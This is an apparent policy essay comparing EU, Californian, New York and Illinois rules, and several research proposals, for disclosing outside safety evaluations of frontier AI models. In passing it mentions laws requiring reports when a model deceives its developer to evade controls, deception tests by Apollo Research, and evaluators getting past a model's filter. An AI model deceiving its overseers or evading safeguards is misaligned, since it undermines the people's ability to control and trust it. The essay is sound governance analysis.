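Signatories have to give the public only a summary of the Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary includes a high-level description of the test results, but leaves out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. One sentence might be enough, saying that tests found some dangerous biological knowledge and that the developer has added safeguards. Developers need not publish a summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model.

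The code does more for the public after a launch. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer". They may not retaliate against these evaluators for publishing, provided the evaluators follow rules such as protecting users' data. A developer can delay publication for at most 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance if publication would materially increase the risk.

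This resembles the American plan to help rating agencies publish ratings nobody had commissioned. But developers still select the evaluators, using criteria they must publish, and the findings come too late to influence the launch.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

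### California's transparency report

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, or a substantially modified one, they must also publish a transparency report. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

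A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The virus example clearly qualifies, but a chatbot that encourages self-harm does not, even if it harms far more than 50 people, because each case is a separate incident.

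The deadline addresses delays like those of Google and xAI in 2025. A developer could not avoid it just by calling a release experimental, as Google did, because SB 53 covers any release for outsiders to use unless its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", but that would now depend on the computing power used to train it rather than on OpenAI's own definition.

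SB 53 does not require any outside tests. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties, but it could probably just say that the developer uses them "where appropriate". If the developer promises something more definite, such as an outside biology test before every major launch, it breaks the law by skipping one. This makes firm promises more valuable to the public but riskier for developers, and gives developers a new reason to prefer the vague wording already common in these frameworks.

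The statement about outside evaluators could work a little like a test registry. Readers who know that an outsider tested a model's knowledge of biology can be suspicious if no result appears. But SB 53 doesn't define the "extent" of outside involvement that developers must report, so one developer might name each evaluator and list the topics and dates, while another might write only that outside experts took part.

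SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, which gives the summaries more force. Under ordinary advertising law, a company can often avoid liability by making no claims, but SB 53 requires large developers to make some. If an evaluator found that a model substantially helped novices grow a virus, and the developer reported only an in-house test that found no such help, California's attorney general would have a strong case. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer with a serious scientific objection to the evaluator's result would have a defence.

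Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and they must keep the unredacted original for five years. These are good rules for a full report, but they do little for a summary, because a developer can leave out an awkward finding without redacting anything.

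Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Even the smallest company that counts as a large developer earns $1 million in under 18 hours. The law also forbids smaller frontier developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, but the final law dropped them. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the date was chosen to give the new profession of AI auditing time to grow. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without strong outside verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. That seems right for selective summaries, since the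 attorney general would first have to learn that a worse result existed.

An employee could provide that information. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a developer's activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger. Developers may not use contracts to prevent such reports. The law's definition of a protected employee doesn't specify the employer, but its rules on workplace notices and internal complaints suggest that it means the developer's own staff, so an evaluator's staff would be unwise to rely on this protection.

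### New York's amended RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires the same transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Its ban on false statements and its redaction rules are nearly identical to California's.

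New York had also considered requiring audits. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the requirement was dropped after months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence.

The amended New York text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), still improves on California's in a few ways. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. Large developers must register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which publishes a list of registered developers. Researchers will therefore be able to use this list to look for missing reports, whereas the Cornell students who searched for hiring audits had no list of companies.

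The new office may also create "reporting or publication requirements" that promote safety and transparency. It could use this power to define "extent", for example by requiring developers to name their evaluators and list the test dates and model versions tested. That would come close to a public register of commissioned tests and would not need another vote in the legislature. However, the examples in the Act concern safety incidents and frameworks, so a developer might challenge such a rule in court.

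### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A company that first qualifies as a large developer after 1 January 2028 has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. The penalties match New York's.

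Illinois's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats most of California's rules on transparency reports. It also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which should help outsiders compare developers and notice gaps.

Section 10(d) of the Illinois law requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, false statements and redactions. Charnock and colleagues mention both this audit and the EU code as examples of legal requirements for outside evaluation, but only the EU code requires outsiders to test the model.

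The audit could nevertheless expose a hidden test result. The auditor is allowed to see all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published. If the developer's transparency report omits an outside evaluator's finding about viruses, an auditor who compares it with the underlying test reports should notice, and must describe any material departure from the law. Whether the auditor finds the omission depends largely on how thoroughly they look, because a developer that left a test out of its transparency report may not volunteer the results to the auditor either.

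In Illinois, within 30 days of receiving an auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted version and a high-level summary. The developer also sends the same redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If they ask for access, they are entitled only to a redacted version. Illinois officials will normally see no more of the report than the public does, whereas the EU's AI Office gets nearly everything.

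A yearly audit is also slow. If a developer launches a model in February 2028 and receives its audit report that December, the public may not read about a missing test result until January 2029. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as employers do under New York City's hiring law. The payment cannot depend on the result, and neither party can have a financial interest in the other. These rules prohibit bribes and shareholdings, but the auditor can still hope to be hired again the next year, and formal safeguards did not keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest. The developer can also forbid the auditor to take notes or remove documents, which protects its secrets but makes the auditor's work harder to check afterwards.

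### Incident reports and test results

All four sets of rules also require developers to report serious incidents, but these duties are narrower than the American rules on chemical hazards because most apply only after harm has occurred. California allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The European Commission's code sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

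The three states also require a developer to report when a model deceives the developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If a model deceived its developer in a test that Apollo Research designed to elicit deception, the developer would not have to report it. The duty might apply if the model unexpectedly deceived the developer during a hacking test. The exception for evaluations prevents large numbers of reports from routine tests, but it also excludes most of the findings that evaluators are hired to produce.

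### Federal attempts to change the rules

President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI shortly before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An executive order alone cannot repeal state laws, so Congress or the courts would have to override them. SB 53 acknowledges that federal law can take precedence.

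In September 2026, Senate opponents blocked a bill that would have required reviews of AI models, so the outside assessments in that month's White House accord remain voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as essentially a national framework, because the large developers do business in all three states.

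A single federal law would spare developers from following three slightly different sets of rules. But if Congress adopted California's terms and barred states from going further, Illinois could no longer require its audit. Illinois will let developers follow a federal standard instead of the state's, provided that the federal standard requires independent audits at least as strict as its own.

### One bad result under each law

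The table covers large developers in the three states and signatories of the code in the EU.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Outside testing | Required, with two exceptions | Not required | Not required | Not required, but a yearly compliance audit is |
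| What the regulator receives | All relevant test results | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | The same as California | The same, plus the redacted audit report |
| What the public receives | A high-level summary, if necessary | A summary of results and of evaluators' involvement, by launch | The same as California | The same, plus the redacted audit report |
| Permitted removals | From the public summary: sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards | Trade secrets and security details, with an explanation | The same as California | The same as California |
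| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Suppose a month before a launch, an outside evaluator tells a large developer that version A of its model gives novices substantial help growing a dangerous virus. Whether anyone else learns of the finding depends on what the developer does next.

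If the developer launches version A anyway, all four laws should lead it to disclose the finding in some form. The AI Office should receive the result itself, and the American public should get a summary of it. The developer could argue that the summary need not include the test because it was exploratory and not part of an assessment under its framework, but a reassuring summary would then probably be misleading. In Illinois, an auditor might catch the omission within a year or so.

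If the developer adds safeguards and launches version B, the AI Office should still learn about the danger without them. The state laws are less clear because they require a summary of the risks "from the frontier model", and the developer could argue that this means the model it released. Omitting the earlier result would be easier to defend if retraining had removed the dangerous knowledge. If version B is just version A behind a filter, the earlier result shows what happens when someone gets past the filter, and a summary that omits it could well mislead readers.

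If the developer abandons the model, none of the laws requires it to publish the result. The European Model Report is due only for models that go on the market, and the states' transparency reports only for models that developers release. The states also require regular confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, but that duty does not clearly cover a finding about how the model might help outsiders. In California or Illinois, an employee who believed the danger remained could still report it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law contains no whistleblower protections.

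## Proposals for a publication rule

Researchers, evaluators and a government institute have proposed rules that would go further than these laws, though most address only part of the problem, such as what a report should contain or who should pay for it.

### Quarterly reports

Charnock and colleagues make the most detailed proposal in their September 2026 paper for GovAI. They want evaluators to work continuously inside developers and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Each report would give the findings, the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations that the developer had not yet carried out. The developer could redact sensitive information within narrow limits, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would say whether any redactions affected the conclusions.

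The developer would then reply publicly, stating which recommendations it would adopt, by when, and why it rejected the others. One senior employee would be accountable for this reply, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board. Charnock and colleagues would postpone reporting to governments until a later stage, because developers may resist it while assessments are voluntary.

Publication on a fixed schedule would not depend on a launch, so findings about an abandoned model could still be released. But the proposal mainly concerns risks from developers' internal use of AI. The paper's three minimum areas do not cover a test of whether a model helps novices grow viruses, although its appendix suggests adding tests of what models can do.

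Charnock and colleagues think that reluctant developers might be more willing to admit evaluators if the contract had an exit clause, which would let the developer limit publication to the purpose and dates of the review. But they leave the clause out of their recommendations, and want guarantees that developers cannot block findings. An exit clause would do less harm if developers had to announce beforehand that a contract contained one, because readers would then know how to interpret a notice that gave only the review's purpose and dates.

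### The Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, published its open letter three days before the GovAI paper. The letter now has more than 200 signatories, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The signatories want evaluators to have no AI company as an owner, no other significant business with AI companies and no reward that depends on the findings. Accenture might not qualify because it also sells help with deploying AI.

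Under the Forum's conditions, each developer would admit several evaluators and let them say publicly where they disagreed with each other or with the developer's staff. Evaluators could speak directly to the board, would be protected from retaliatory lawsuits, and would keep their funding after an unflattering report. A developer could request redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, personal privacy, security or public safety.

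The time limit would stop a developer from holding a draft until after a launch, as OpenAI's 2025 clause allowed. But the letter does not say how many days the developer would have, and "intellectual property" could still cover most of the useful evidence, as it did in METR's October report on Anthropic.

The letter cites the Forum's earlier standard, AEF-1, as an example of suitable terms. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has large gaps. Its employment check does not cover recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting or pending job offers, and an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in those companies. The cooling-off periods that Charnock and colleagues suggest would address the job offers but make evaluators harder to recruit. Bak-Coleman also objects that a developer can use future access as leverage, which is harder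 to address with any disclosure rule.

### Levels of assurance

Readers who learn that an outside auditor found a model safe also need to know how thoroughly the auditor could examine it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show this. Level 1 is the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. Level 2 is a near-term goal for the leading developers. At this level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, but at level 4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

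The full audit report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when those assumptions no longer held, for example after a major update to the model.

Publishing an audit's level would reveal no trade secrets, but it could mislead people who mistook the level for a grade, because a level 2 audit might find that a company's safety practices were terrible.

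### A common fund for evaluators

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for the largest. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and periodically change the evaluators assigned to each company.

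This would bring AI testing closer to the reformed pollution audits in Gujarat. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* reports that some outside evaluators currently receive funding from developers they help to evaluate. It traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a similar body that would both fund and accredit evaluators.

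Some evaluators defend being paid by the companies whose products they test. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve a fair market price for their work, and that clients should generally pay it until better mechanisms exist. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the result and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off the evaluation of that company. These precautions are sensible, but a client who dislikes the results can still choose not to hire Apollo again.

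One weakness of the fund is its tie to AI developers, since Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, should provide the first money and bring the founders together. The fund also would not by itself make results public, although it could refuse to pay for a test unless the developer agreed to publication.

### What to publish and what to withhold

The Canadian AI Safety Institute distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand a result, governments and other trusted bodies can receive more sensitive details under controls, and the developer may need everything that would help it fix the model. At a minimum, evaluators should state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact version and settings, the uncertainties and any conflicts of interest.

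If the questions are too dangerous to publish, evaluators can explain how they wrote and checked them, perhaps with harmless invented examples. The guidance cannot override a contract that forbids publication, but developers would find it harder to cite security as the reason for suppressing a finding that contains nothing dangerous.

### A registry of commissioned tests

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for a registry of commissioned AI tests, but such a registry could combine the features of the drug and food registries that suit AI. Before a test began, the developer and the evaluator would each file a short confidential record of what the test would measure. The records would become public when the model launched or, if the developer abandoned it, after a fixed period such as a year.

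The registry should cover every test that an outside organisation runs for a developer, along with any in-house test that the developer relies on when deciding whether to launch a product. New York's new office for frontier developers could perhaps run the registry.

The closest published proposal is in Charnock and colleagues' paper, which includes the option of announcing that a review took place. Unlike an announcement made afterwards, a record made beforehand would reveal a test that the developer cancelled halfway. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators should try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. Recording those claims in the registry would make it harder to change what is being tested after seeing the results.

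### Publishing after a fix

Security researchers who find a flaw in software often tell its maker privately and publish once the maker has had time to fix it. Many set a deadline so that a slow maker cannot postpone publication forever. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop at which several speakers wanted similar practices for AI. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said it was unclear whom to tell about a flaw in a model's API, since such a flaw affects both the developer and the businesses that use the model.

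AI flaws are also harder to fix. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out that a flaw can lie in the model or in any of the software around it. A software patch can remove a flaw completely, but retraining a model might only reduce dangerous answers from one in ten to one in a thousand. The developer and evaluator could argue for months about whether that counts as a fix, so a deadline is essential. The European code's limit of 30 business days for certain outside findings, with exceptions, is a reasonable starting point. Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face presented a version for AI that also includes an adjudication process.

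### Whether companies respond to published findings

Publication is more useful if companies act on the results. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for evidence that companies do. It covered 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of their 1,120 findings, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer and concerned a possible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

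Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk, and for 154 of those (86%) the authors found no specific and proportionate public response. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and attributed it to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

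The 86% figure may include findings that companies acted on, because the study counts a company as not responding if it repaired a fault quietly or announced the repair without crediting the evaluator. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic fixed a gap in its monitoring less than 24 hours after METR found it. If only METR had reported that repair, it would not have counted as a response. The study also covers only published findings, many of them from uninvited tests, so it does not measure how developers respond to confidential commissioned reports.

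Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a warning had any effect. The public replies that Charnock and colleagues recommend would provide much of this information with little effort. Without them, a company could cite its outside assessments as proof of responsibility while changing nothing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* similarly warns that a poorly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

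Many of the same people contributed to these proposals. Stephen Casper, an author of the Belfer study, also helped write the GovAI paper and *Frontier AI Auditing* and signed the Forum's letter. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, and their employers could gain work if developers followed its advice. So the broad agreement among the proposals is weaker evidence than it looks.

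### One bad result under each proposal

Suppose that on 10 March an evaluator finds that 18 of 40 novices using version A of an unreleased model can write a workable plan for growing a dangerous virus, compared with 6 of 40 novices using only internet search. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The developer adds a filter and launches version B on 10 April, but the evaluator can get past the filter until the developer improves it on 20 May.

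The table assumes that each proposal covers this test and that the developer complies.

| Proposal | Board | Government | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues | Soon after 10 March, if the concern is serious or unresolved | Only under a later extension | By about mid-June, with the developer's reply to follow |
| The same, if the developer uses an exit clause | As above | As above | Only the purpose and dates of the review |
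| AI Evaluator Forum | Promptly, from the evaluator | No clear provision | After a redaction period of unspecified length |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Full report, no set date | Full report in some cases | Summary or redacted report, no set date |
| Common fund | No rule | No rule | No rule, unless the fund requires publication |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | No specific rule | Sensitive details under controls, no set date | The finding without dangerous details, no set date |
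| Test registry | No rule | Depends on who runs the registry | On 10 April, that the test took place; the result only if the rules require it |
| Publication after a fix, with a 30-business-day limit | No rule | No rule | By about 21 April, or after 20 May if an exception applies |

None of the proposals guarantees that the public learns the result before the launch, but a board that hears of it in March can still postpone the launch. With a registry, a bank could at least see on launch day that a biology test existed and ask for the result. Adding a deadline would make the finding public in April or May, while the evaluator withheld the prompts that defeated the filter.

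### Objections to a publication rule

When a model runs on the developer's own computers, delaying publication until a fix works addresses most of the concern about helping attackers. Delay does not work for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot repair copies that other people already have. For these models, the evaluator should warn governments first and then publish the finding without the method, since attackers may discover the fault anyway and everyone else needs time to prepare.

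Evaluators can publish results without the test questions so that developers can't train on them. The Canadian institute recommends withholding a large proportion of the questions because developers can generate new training data from even a partial release. Secrecy makes mistakes harder to spot, as the errors in FrontierMath showed, so a second evaluator should be able to inspect the hidden questions.

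Trade secrets are harder to handle when the secret is itself the evidence, as in METR's report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Narrow redaction rights would not help readers much in such cases. The best response is to let several evaluators see the evidence and publish their disagreements, as the Forum suggests, and to have someone other than the developer settle disputes over redactions.

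A small company could not easily host a permanent team of evaluators or review a long report every quarter. The Canadian institute says that disclosure should be proportionate to a system's potential impact and risk. That is a better basis than company size, because a small developer can also release a dangerous model. A registry entry would cost almost nothing, and standard contracts would save legal fees. Under Koivula and Tlaie's formula, a company that spent $20 million on AI equipment would pay the common fund only $10,000.

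The economists' worry that a duty to publish would reduce voluntary testing applies to these proposals too. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that detailed reports and direct warnings to governments might each make developers less willing to take part. The best response is to require tests for the most serious risks, and to treat in-house and outside testing alike where tests are optional. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's embedded reports in October 2026 without any law requiring it to, which is some evidence that the worry is exaggerated. But Anthropic was under unusual public scrutiny, and a less prominent developer might have stopped inviting evaluators instead.
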